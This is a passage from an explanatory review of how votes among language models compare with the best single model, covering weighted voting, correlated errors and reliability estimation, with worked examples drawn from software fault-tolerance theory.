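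*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found similar agreement on medical exam questions. All twelve models it compared missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same wrong answer. Some of these answers may not be mistakes, because Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 107 answer keys for the study and judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

### Kim's test of 31,900 groups

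In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) measured how often a group's vote beats its best member, using all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models from a pool of 30 language models. On a sample of 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects with up to ten options per question, the models' accuracy ranged from 49% for GPT-4o mini to 85% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Kim based the main results on the 356 questions that all 30 models answered in a form the scoring program could read.

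Of the 4,060 groups of three, 9.98% were more accurate than their best member. Over all 31,900 groups the figure is only 1.27%, mostly because the scoring rule requires more than half of the members to be right. Under that rule, a pair can never beat its better member, and a group of four gets no credit when it splits two against two. When Kim left out the questions with such splits, 8.5% of the groups of four beat their best member.

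The comparison is a little unfair to voting because Kim picked the best member using the same questions used to score it, so a model that was merely lucky on those questions looks better than it is. Kim therefore ran a second test over 20 random splits of the questions, choosing the best member on one half and comparing it with the vote on the other. The share of trios whose vote beat the chosen model rose, but only to 18.71%.

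These percentages depend somewhat on which questions are included. The 144 questions that Kim dropped were harder, with an average accuracy of 66% compared with 79% for those kept, and the models disagreed on them more. Scoring each trio on every question to which all three members gave a readable answer restored some of the dropped questions and lowered the success rate to 8.05%. A repeat with 29 models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, gave 1.09% over all group sizes, close to the original 1.27%.

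Kim's count includes every trio, and many combine one of the best models with two much weaker ones, so 10% is not the chance of success for someone who picks three models of similar quality. But applying the break-even condition to the accuracies that Kim lists for the 30 models suggests that about two thirds of the trios would have beaten their best member if errors had been independent, even on yes-or-no questions. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from models making the same mistakes, as the coding agents did in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, rather than from unequal accuracy.

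### What some member knew and what the vote returned

In each of Kim's groups, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. An oracle, Kim's term for a judge who always knows which member to believe, would therefore have outperformed the best member in every group. The majority vote, however, usually did worse than the best member.

A majority vote selects the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If one of three models answers correctly and the other two make the same mistake, the vote selects the mistake. In the earlier example, where the leading model has an accuracy of 0.99 and its two independent partners have 0.80 each, at least one model is right on 99.96% of yes-or-no questions, but the majority is right on only 95.68%.

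The Colombian law benchmark has a wide gap of this kind. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, about 14 percentage points more than the vote achieved. Part of that gap may be luck rather than knowledge that a better method could recover, since 15 models guessing at random on a test with four options would include the right answer about 98.7% of the time. Kim's finding is also less impressive than it sounds, because a single question is enough for a group to count.

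Engineers who want to recover more of this knowledge often use a diversity measure to look for models that differ from one another. Kim tested five such measures and found that several mainly reflect how accurate the models are.

The clearest case is a measure Kim calls strict diversity. It is the share of questions on which at least one model in a pair is wrong, averaged over the pairs in a group. It rises when models fail on different questions, but also when they fail more often. Across the trios, its rank correlation with the average error rate was 0.991, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the trios identically. An operator who picked the most "diverse" trio by this measure would in practice pick one of the weakest.

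The best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy together accounted for 92% of the variation in another measure, disagreement (how often exactly one of two models is right), and 86% of the variation in co-failure (how often both are wrong). They accounted for 56% of the variation in a more elaborate measure based on the overlap between sets of errors, and 45% in another elaborate measure called focal diversity.

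Part of this follows from arithmetic. For any two models,

average error rate = co-failure + ½ × disagreement,

because a question that both miss counts fully towards the average and a question that one misses counts half. Among pairs with the same average accuracy, more disagreement and less co-failure are therefore the same thing, and a study that treats them as separate causes is counting one fact twice.

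Before any adjustment, trios that scored higher on strict diversity gained less from voting, with a correlation of −0.650. After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of the best member and the group's average accuracy, the correlation became +0.339, and a more flexible adjustment reduced it to +0.092. Only co-failure's correlation with the gain kept the same sign throughout. Trios that shared more errors gained less, with a correlation of −0.432 after adjustment, but this ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57 depending on the questions and models. The correlation was weakest on hard questions and almost disappeared when Kim used only nine models from Chinese developers.

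Knowing this helps little in choosing a group. Kim used co-failure on half of the questions to predict which trios would beat their best member on the other half. The predictions ranked a winning trio above a losing one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Votes on medical and bioengineering questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal compared twelve models, one smaller and one larger from each of six developers, on 3,076 questions from four medical tests. A majority vote of all twelve was right on 88.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 88.3%. The difference is about nine questions and could easily be due to chance. The vote did well considering that the weakest voter, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on only about 65% of the questions, but it cost 10.2 times as much as the best model alone.

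Nananukul and Kejriwal then used the answer key to find the best committee of any size. It had four members and reached 89.4%, a gain of 1.1 percentage points for 3.1 times the price. No method that lacked the answers could have chosen a better committee for these questions. Combining the smaller models didn't help. All six together scored 85.1%, compared with 86.8% for the best of them alone, and no smaller committee drawn from the six beat that model either.

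Voting did slightly better in bioengineering. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 359 multiple-choice questions written by specialists. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 90.0% correctly. A vote of the top three models also scored 90.0%, while votes of the top five and top seven each scored 91.1%, or four more questions correct. These groups included only strong models, so they avoided most of the harm that the break-even condition predicts. They gained little because the best models tended to fail on the same questions.

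Ye and colleagues also tried every possible group of three, five and seven models. The best group scored 92.5% and had five members, including Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model. One member of a group of five can change the result only when the other four are split, so Qwen may have been a useful tie-breaker. Its inclusion may also have been luck. There are 20,349 ways to choose five models from 21, and when that many groups are compared on 359 questions, the top score will be partly due to chance. Ye and colleagues present the figure as an upper limit for the same reason.

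Closely matched models also gained almost nothing on a task closer to oversight, judging other models' answers. *SLMJury* (2026) used small language models as judges and tried all ten panels of three from the five best. The best panel was right on 89.61% of cases and the best single judge on 89.55%. *SLMJury* attributes the tiny gain to the judges' shared errors.

A mixed vote may also be less useful than spending the same money on more answers from the leading model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) asked models each question several times, took the most common answer, and sometimes let a second model override the first. When the first model was R1-8B, combining it with either of two stronger models was less accurate than taking eight answers from the stronger model alone, even though the combination used more computation. A mixed vote should therefore have to beat several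 answers from the leading model, not just one.

The results for small specialised models are more favourable. Mehrabi and colleagues compared a majority vote of six models with the best single model on four tests. Each model had seven or eight billion parameters and was trained either for a field such as law or medicine or for general use.

| Test | Best model's lead over the second | Best single model | Majority vote |
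|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.0 points | 33.8% | 37.3% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 8.2 points | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.6 points | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 11.6 points | 53.9% | 51.0% |

The vote beat the best model on the two tests where that model's lead was smallest, and did worse than it on the other two. Four results are too few to establish a rule, but they match what the break-even condition predicts. The GPQA result also shows the effect of having more than two answer choices. Every model got most of the questions wrong, and on yes-or-no questions a vote among such models would have reduced accuracy.

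### When the operator does not know which model is best

Defenders of voting can reply that all of these comparisons are with a model the operator may be unable to identify. Kim accepts that uncertainty about which model is best matters in practice, which is the reason for the second test. For someone who has to choose blindly, the fair comparison is with the average model, which voting usually beats.

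In the example with a leading model at 0.99 and two partners at 0.80, picking one of the three at random gives an expected accuracy of 0.863 on yes-or-no questions, while voting gives 0.957. Picking a single model is better than voting only if the operator is at least 83% sure of identifying the leading one. If the partners are at 0.90, the required confidence rises to 98%, because voting is then almost as accurate as the best model and still avoids the risk of picking a weaker one.

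The strength of the reply therefore depends on how hard it is to find the best model. Kim's second test suggests that it is often fairly easy. Kim chose the best member of each trio using only 178 questions, and that model still did at least as well as the vote in about 81% of trios. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) similarly advises researchers who label texts with language models to compare the best model with the combined answer on examples with known labels, and to use the single model if combining brings no improvement.

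Following that advice requires examples that resemble the real work and have known answers, which an operator doesn't always have. Published rankings are a poor replacement because they change quickly and differ between kinds of task. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* also warns against discarding all but the best model too quickly, because a model that is worse overall may be better on some part of the data.

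Unequal votes may still provide some of the protection. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates each model's reliability without an answer key and weights its vote accordingly. The weighted vote matched or beat the best member in 82% of groups of three and 96% of groups of five.

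## Giving better models more weight

A simple majority gives the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. An operator who has some idea of how reliable each model is can instead hold a weighted vote, which gives more reliable models more influence. Economists have worked out the best weights for yes-or-no questions. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best decision rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as three department heads who run a firm together. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the resulting rule and examine what changes when the members' errors are not independent.

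### The log-odds rule

Each model gets a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. The group adds up the weights of the models that chose each answer and takes the answer with the larger total.

The logarithm comes from how independent evidence combines. Suppose yes and no are equally likely before anyone answers. If a member that is right 90% of the time answers yes, then yes is nine times as likely as no. Each further independent yes multiplies those odds by that member's odds of being right, and each no divides them. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the answer with the larger total weight is more probable. No other way of combining the same answers can be right more often.

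A leading model with an accuracy of 0.99 has a weight of 4.60. The table shows how many equal partners must all disagree with it to outvote it, and how accurate the weighted vote is with that many partners.

| Accuracy of each partner | Weight of each partner | Partners needed to outvote the leading model | Accuracy of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2 | 0.9966 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3 | 0.9963 |
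| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 | 0.9925 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 6 | 0.9905 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 12 | 0.9900 |

Two partners at 0.90 have a combined weight of 4.39, so they can never outvote the leading model. Adding a third cuts the errors from 100 in 10,000 to 37. With partners at 0.80, it takes four to improve on the leading model alone. The weighted vote of those five models is right 99.25% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a simple majority. The benefit shrinks quickly as the partners get worse, and twelve partners at 0.60 correct only about one extra answer in 200,000.

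In a group of three, a weighted vote reduces to a simple majority if any two members together outweigh the third. Otherwise, the leading model outweighs the other two combined, and its answer always stands. The boundary between these cases, where the leading model's weight equals the combined weight of the other two, is the break-even condition for an unweighted vote, written in logarithms. Shapley and Grofman give an example with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, where the best rule is to always follow the third member. If the first member's accuracy rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

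Larger groups allow rules between these two extremes. In the earlier example of two voters at 90% and three at 60%, weighting raises the group's accuracy from 87.7% to 92.7%. The two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they don't. Shapley and Grofman note that many different sets of weights produce this same rule, because a rule depends only on which combinations of members can win. Rough weights are therefore often good enough. They are most likely to give the wrong rule when two rules are almost equally accurate, in which case the mistake lowers accuracy only slightly.

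Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose the three partners at 0.90 are copies of one model and always give the same answer. The formula still gives them a combined weight of 6.59, so they win every disagreement with the leading model, and the group's accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.90. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating members whose errors are correlated as one bloc, finding the best rule within the bloc, and then giving the bloc a single weight based on its accuracy. The three copies would then count once, with a weight of 2.20. An operator could treat several models from one lineage the same way.

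### Maximum likelihood voting in software

Software engineers had dropped the assumption that all versions are equally good long before anyone used voting among language models. In 1995 Y. W. Leung proposed maximum likelihood voting, which uses each version's record of reliability. Kim, Vouk and McAllister describe and test the method in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*. Vouk and McAllister had earlier worked on the 1987 report that treated all versions as equally reliable.

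The voter needs the versions' outputs, an estimate of each version's reliability, and the number r of possible outputs. For each possible output, it calculates how likely the observed outputs would be if that one were correct. A version with reliability p that returned the output contributes a factor of p. A version that returned something else contributes (1 − p)/(r − 1), its chance of producing that particular wrong output. The voter multiplies these factors and picks the output with the highest product.

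Suppose that a version with accuracy 0.99 returns A and two versions with accuracy 0.80 return B. With only two possible outputs, the products are 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0396 for A and 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064 for B. A therefore has about an 86% chance of being correct, even though two of the three versions returned B. With ten possible outputs, two versions are unlikely to return the same wrong one by chance, so B becomes the better choice, with about a 59% chance of being correct.

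Leung assumed that versions fail independently, that there are a finite number r of possible outputs, only one of them correct, and that a failing version is equally likely to produce any of the wrong ones. If all versions are equally reliable and each is right with probability greater than 1/r, the method picks the most common output. Leung also proposed a cautious variant that returns an answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds a set threshold and otherwise warns the user.

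Thirty years later, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derived the same weights for language models answering multiple-choice questions. With K options, a model's weight is its log-odds plus ln(K − 1). The added term is the same for every model and grows with K, so extra options raise the combined weight of several weaker models that agree by more than they raise the weight of one strong model. The paper also proves that the weighted vote beats its best member unless that member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

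Kim and colleagues tested maximum likelihood voting on 20 avionics programs. They used versions from before acceptance testing so that failures would be common. The programs' failure rates ranged from 0.4% to about 60%, and many of the failures were shared. They estimated each program's reliability on 500 random inputs, then ran groups of three, five and seven programs on another 500. They also changed the voter to break ties by choosing the most reliable program's output instead of a random one.

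Simple majority voting usually did worse than the best program in the group, especially in small groups. The weighted vote usually did at least as well as the best program, and sometimes better. This is a good result for weighting, because Kim and colleagues picked the best program with hindsight, based on failures on the same test inputs.

One exception was a group of five programs in which the weighted vote was right on 481 of 500 inputs, the simple majority on 486, and the best program on all 500. The estimated failure rates imply that, when there were only two outputs to choose from, at least three of the other four programs had to agree on a wrong output to overrule the best one. Shared failures are therefore the likely cause. Kim and colleagues concluded that the method's advantage over majority voting is only statistical, and that such exceptions raise safety concerns about using it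 where lives are at stake.

### Questions a weaker model can rescue or damage

When two models each answer a yes-or-no question once, the one with the larger weight always wins, so adding the weaker model changes nothing. The weaker model can change the result if each model answers several times, because an unsure model splits its votes. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, worked out when adding a weaker model this way helps.

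Call the stronger model's accuracy p and the weaker model's q, so that the capability gap is p − q. The models disagree in correctness on two kinds of question. The weaker model can rescue those that it gets right and the stronger one gets wrong, a share r of the total. It can damage those that it gets wrong and the stronger one gets right, a share d. If both are right on a share c, then p = c + d and q = c + r, and subtracting gives

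d − r = p − q.

A weaker model can always damage more questions than it can rescue, and the difference equals the capability gap, whether or not the models' errors are independent. On the October physics test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra, so the questions it could damage outnumbered those it could rescue by 11 in every 100.

Let α be the fraction of rescue questions that the combined vote gets right and γ the fraction of damage questions that it gets wrong. The change in accuracy is then approximately

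αr − γd = (α − γ)r − γ(p − q).

Ali leaves out the rare cases in which the vote is right on a question that both models got wrong, or wrong on one that both got right, and shows that these cases have little effect in practice. The vote's rate of rescues has to exceed its rate of damage by enough to make up for the larger number of questions at risk of damage.

The size of r depends on how closely the two models' successes match. An ordinary correlation is misleading here, because two models with different accuracies can't succeed on exactly the same questions. Their highest possible correlation is below 1, so a pair with a wide gap looks more diverse than it is. Ali therefore divides the correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. The result, the accuracy-adjusted correlation, is

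φ = (c − pq)/(q(1 − p)),

and it follows that r = q(1 − p)(1 − φ). A value of 1 means that the weaker model is right only where the stronger one is also right, and so can rescue nothing. A value of 0 means that their successes are independent. Pairs in Ali's largest test had values from 0.48 to 0.78, so the weaker model could rescue only about a fifth to a half as many questions as it could if errors were independent.

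Ali also derives a ceiling on the gain from any method of choosing between the two models' answers, even with perfect judgment about which to believe. This ceiling is the smaller of q and 1 − p. If m is the average of the two accuracies, the ceiling equals the smaller of m and 1 − m, minus half the gap between the accuracies. For a fixed m, each extra percentage point of gap therefore lowers the ceiling by half a percentage point.

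That last result holds only if the average accuracy stays fixed, in which case a wider gap also means a better leading model with fewer errors left to correct. If the leading model stays at 0.99 while its partner falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the ceiling stays at one percentage point. The ceiling doesn't account for the additional questions on which the weaker partner can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

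### Ali's results for 45 pairs

Ali tested ten open-weight models of 20 to 31 billion parameters, which make 45 pairs. Each model answered every question 24 times. In the main test, Ali gave the weaker model 40% of the vote and the stronger one 60%, and compared the result with the stronger model's most common answer.

| Test | Questions | Pairs that gained | Rank correlation between gap and gain |
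|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 3,000 | 20 of 45 | −0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 11 of 45 | −0.42 |
| Digital forensics with tools | 98 | 7 of 45 | −0.80 |

On SuperGPQA, the vote got about a third of the rescue questions right and about a sixth of the damage questions wrong. At those average rates, a pair gains only if its capability gap is smaller than roughly the share of questions that the weaker model can rescue. The largest gain was 2.7 percentage points. The two most accurate models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, gained 1.5 points at the 40:60 split. With equal weights, they gained 1.9 points, from 69.0% to 70.8%.

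The same two models did worse together on GPQA Diamond at every weight Ali tried. On the forensic tasks, where models investigated disk images and network traffic, the 40:60 vote lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and for 35 of the 45 pairs, no weight helped.

One forensic pair shows how small a weaker model's weight may need to be. Qwen 3.6 27B was right on 31.1% of the questions and Gemma 4 31B on 22.4%. With equal weights, the pair scored 30.6%. When Gemma's weight was between a twelfth and a sixth of Qwen's, the score rose to 32.7%, because Gemma could break ties among Qwen's answers but couldn't outvote them when they agreed. The gain comes from two questions, one of which counts only in part, so it may be luck. The forensic scores are also somewhat artificial, because Ali grouped all correct free-text answers together before counting votes, which a working system couldn't do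 without knowing the right answer.

Ali calibrated the formula on SuperGPQA and used it unchanged to rank the pairs on the other two tests. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual gains was 0.51 on GPQA Diamond and 0.84 on the forensic tasks. The unadjusted correlation between models barely predicted the gains on any of the three tests. But the formula requires questions with known answers, and an operator who has those can test the combined vote directly. With two answers per model, a direct trial ranked the SuperGPQA pairs better than the formula, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.73.

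Adding a much weaker model can still improve on the best model's score. In *Best-of-∞* (2026), Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada calculated the best weights for models that answer a question as many times as necessary. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a weighted vote between a model that scored 90.0% and one that scored 73.0% reached 93.3%. That is only one more correct answer than the better model's score, since the exam has 30 problems, and they chose the weights knowing the answers. When they chose weights on the 2024 exam and used them on the 2025 one, the weighted vote at least matched the best single model in 106 of 165 groups of three models and did worse in the other 59.

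### Choosing models that make different mistakes

If models share mistakes, choosing which models to include may matter more than weighting their votes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that when errors are independent, the best group of any given size consists of the most accurate models. A less accurate model is therefore a better choice only when the more accurate one repeats mistakes already present in the group.

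Their method starts with the best model and adds one at a time, choosing whichever gives the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. They tested it on true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. The five models it selected from a pool of twelve had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. The five most accurate were mostly OpenAI models, which tended to be wrong on the same statements. The selected group contained two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot and Google, even though the Google model was right on only 72.9% of statements, compared with 83.1% for the best OpenAI model.

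Combining models gives only a small gain over one good model. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9%. Five well-chosen models lowered that by about 0.6 percentage points, while the five most accurate did not lower it at all. On general knowledge questions from MMLU, six well-chosen models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate and about 15.0% for the best model alone. Using all thirteen models raised the error rate to 17.1%, partly because the method has to learn what each pattern of answers means, and thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns.

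Turkmen and colleagues also tried selecting models with a rule that rewards accuracy but penalises any similarity between their answers. The rule soon added GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest models available, and the group's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Good models give similar answers mostly because they are right, so penalising similarity tends to favour weak models.

Having a model read the other models' reasoning can produce larger gains than counting their votes. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the answers of several "proposers" to a "summarizer" model that wrote the final answer. They selected five proposers from 40 candidates, made from eight models with five prompts each. Their most successful selection method adds whichever proposer most improves the summarizer's accuracy on 400 questions with known answers.

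On competition mathematics, with Aya Expanse as the summarizer, this method reached 65.4%, while using the five most accurate proposers gave 37.7%. But giving the summarizer all 40 answers worked just as well (65.8%). On MMLU-Pro with the full set of models, using the most accurate proposers was slightly better (74.6% compared with 73.8%). The method came first or second in five of six settings, so it is a fairly safe choice, but its selection step took about 16,000 calls to the summarizer.

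Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the summarizer how accurate each proposer was, an informal way of weighting. With the proposers in random order, this raised accuracy from 49.8% to 53.8% on the mathematics questions and from 40.1% to 44.8% on MMLU-Pro. On a test of causal reasoning, it lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.4%, so knowing its sources' reliability doesn't always help a language model.

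### Where the weights come from

All these methods require knowing how reliable each model is on the kind of question at hand, and high reliabilities are hard to measure. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 test questions. The formula would then give it an infinite weight, and no number of partners could outvote it. If it made three mistakes instead, its weight would be 3.48, and two partners that are each right 90% of the time could outvote it. The avionics programs show the same problem. One failed on 0.4% of the first 500 inputs and on none of the second 500.

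Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, note that the original theorem does not cover reliabilities estimated from data, and study that case separately. An operator can limit the harm from estimation errors by capping the weights or treating a perfect score as slightly less than perfect, but this only replaces missing evidence with a cautious guess.

Evidence for setting weights is scarcest on new and dangerous tasks, where operators most need it. A new task has no past questions with known answers. For a dangerous task, such as deciding whether a change to a computer system opens a security hole, the operator needs past cases that include serious failures, which are rare and hard to produce on purpose. Weights from familiar tasks may not suit a new one. Suppose the leading model was 99% accurate in tests and its two partners were 80% accurate, but all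 three are 80% accurate on a new kind of yes-or-no question. Under the old weights, the leading model's answer still always decides the result, so the group is right 80% of the time. A simple majority would be right 89.6% of the time if errors were independent.

Weights also go out of date when a developer replaces a model. In the earlier example of an upgrade from 0.97 to 0.99, two partners at 0.90 can outvote the new model if it keeps the old weight of 3.48, but not if its weight is updated to 4.60. With new models arriving as often as they did in autumn 2026, an operator would have to repeat the measurements every few weeks.

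### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Models that are right tend to agree, so the pattern of agreement gives some information about which models are reliable. Ai and colleagues use this pattern to estimate each model's accuracy without known answers, and then apply the optimal weights. They report that this consistently beat majority voting on MMLU, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and a maternal health dataset.

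A simplified case shows how such a method can work. For a yes-or-no question, let u = 2p − 1, which is a model's accuracy minus its error rate. If errors are independent, two models agree with probability (1 + u₁u₂)/2, so their agreement rate reveals the product u₁u₂. Three models have three agreement rates and therefore three products, and

u₁² = (u₁u₂)(u₁u₃)/(u₂u₃).

Suppose a leading model has an accuracy of 0.99 and its two partners each have an accuracy of 0.80. The leading model agrees with each partner on 79.4% of questions, and the partners agree with each other on 68%. The formula gives u₁ = 0.98, which corresponds to the leading model's correct accuracy of 0.99.

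Suppose the two partners now share most of their mistakes. Each is still wrong on 20% of questions, but both are wrong on 15%, so they agree 90% of the time. The same calculation now estimates the leading model's accuracy at about 0.83 and each partner's at about 0.95. The operator would conclude that the best model was the worst and let the other two outvote it.

Ai and colleagues make the same independence assumption in their main results, though they extend the theory to cases without it. They also assume that every model does at least as well as guessing and that the order of the options doesn't affect its choice. They shuffle the options so that a wrong answer is equally likely to appear under any letter, but two models can still choose the same wrong answer, as most of the failing models did on the Colombian law questions.

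A simpler approach is to score each model by how often it agrees with the group's most common answer. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested this by asking four models, each in a fast and a slower reasoning mode, which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. The models were very unequal, but their scores still had a correlation of 0.998 with their true accuracy. The best fast model agreed with the group on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, while the worst agreed on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%. The exception was a chart on which every symbol pointed right. Both agreement and accuracy overstated how well the models could read that chart, because they tended to answer "right" wherever a symbol pointed.

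Agreement can also show whether a task is suitable for models at all. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used three models to infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were more accurate in the settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between agreement and accuracy. Measuring agreement helps a researcher decide whether to trust the models as a group on a new population, but not which model to trust when they disagree.

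Another way to identify the better models is to ask one model to rate the others. Shapley and Grofman similarly suggested that human experts without a track record could judge one another's competence. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the proposers' responses and chose the five with the best grades. The summarizer then scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 74.6% when they chose by measured accuracy. When Aya Expanse, a weaker judge, did the grading, the summarizer scored 71.0%.

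## Whether weaker models fail on different inputs from stronger ones

A weaker model can improve on a stronger one only on inputs where the stronger one fails and the weaker one succeeds. The weaker model's failure rate alone doesn't show how often that happens. Suppose the stronger model fails on 2% of inputs and the weaker one on 10%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.2% of inputs, leaving 1.8% where the weaker model could correct the stronger one.

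The trailing model might instead fail on every input where the leading model fails, so that their failures are *nested*. Both then fail on the same 2% of inputs, and the trailing model can't correct any of the leading model's errors. It can still make the combined result worse, because it also fails on another 8% of inputs, which the leading model gets right.

Failures in real pairs of models usually fall between perfectly nested and independent. They would be perfectly nested if difficulty were a single scale and each model solved everything up to its own limit, and independent if the inputs that one model found hard were no harder than average for the other.

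### Why separately written programs fail together

As mentioned earlier, even programs written in isolation tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. To work out how often, Eckhardt and Lee define θ(x), for each input x, as the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs drawn separately from that population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

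probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the prediction from independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two equally likely conditions. In the first condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and in the second 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Seeing one coin land tails makes the second condition more likely, which makes tails more likely for the other coin.

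The effect is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, one input accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while four rarer inputs cause all the failures. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 3 times in 100,000, but they actually do so about 370 times. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing on the same input.

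Hard inputs also limit what extra versions can achieve. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but with the spread of difficulty they assume, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. If more than half of all programs would fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to get that input wrong.

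### Different development methods and unequal members

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population, so neither is expected to be better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

probability that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

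The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that joint failures could even disappear if, for every input, at least one of the methods never produces a program that fails on it. Negative covariance is hard to find in practice. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted faults.

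The same formula works for two finished models if θ is 1 where a model fails and 0 where it succeeds. If the models fail on 2% and 10% of inputs, the covariance can range from −0.002, when they never fail together, to 0.018, when the weaker model fails on every input where the stronger one does. It can't be higher because the two can't fail together more often than the stronger model fails.

A weak model can be a poor partner even if its failures have low covariance with the stronger model's. Littlewood and colleagues note that pairing the best available method with a very different but much less reliable one can produce programs that fail together more often than two programs built with the best method. In the example above, the leading model fails on 2% of inputs, so an independent partner that fails on 10% gives a co-failure rate of 0.2%. A partner that also fails on only 2% would give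 a lower rate as long as it failed on fewer than a tenth of the inputs the leading model fails on, which is five times the share expected under independence.

Littlewood and Miller's results in favour of diverse methods assume that the methods are equally good on average, so they don't settle the choice between a strong partner and a weak one. The results are also for systems that need only one version to work. For a majority vote among three versions, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule. A vote among equally good models can even fail more often than any one of them. Suppose each pair of three models fails together on a different 1% of inputs, and there are no other failures. Each model then fails on 2% of inputs, but the vote fails on 3%.

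Both theories assume that the teams work in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini show that a shared influence, such as an ambiguous specification or a common set of tests, adds a further covariance, so two programs may fail together on a particular input more often than its difficulty for each would suggest. AI developers share such influences when they train on much the same text. Sharing can still be worthwhile if it makes each program reliable enough that joint failures become rarer despite the higher correlation.

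### Evidence that stronger models make more similar mistakes

The theory doesn't predict whether models' failures become more or less alike as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which would favour pairing a model with a weaker one. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions).

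When two models both got a question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One unexpectedly similar pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of their shared mistakes, although the companies had disclosed no connection between the models.

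The regression for Helm predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, will choose the same wrong option on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. If one of the models is instead one standard deviation below average, the figure is about 58%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the two figures are closer, at about 45% and 38%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

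similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Independent models therefore score 0 on the measure, and models that always agree score 1. The measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

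Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. On both tests, the more accurate the band, the more its models resembled one another. Because the comparison stays within bands, it doesn't show how closely a strong model resembles a weak one.

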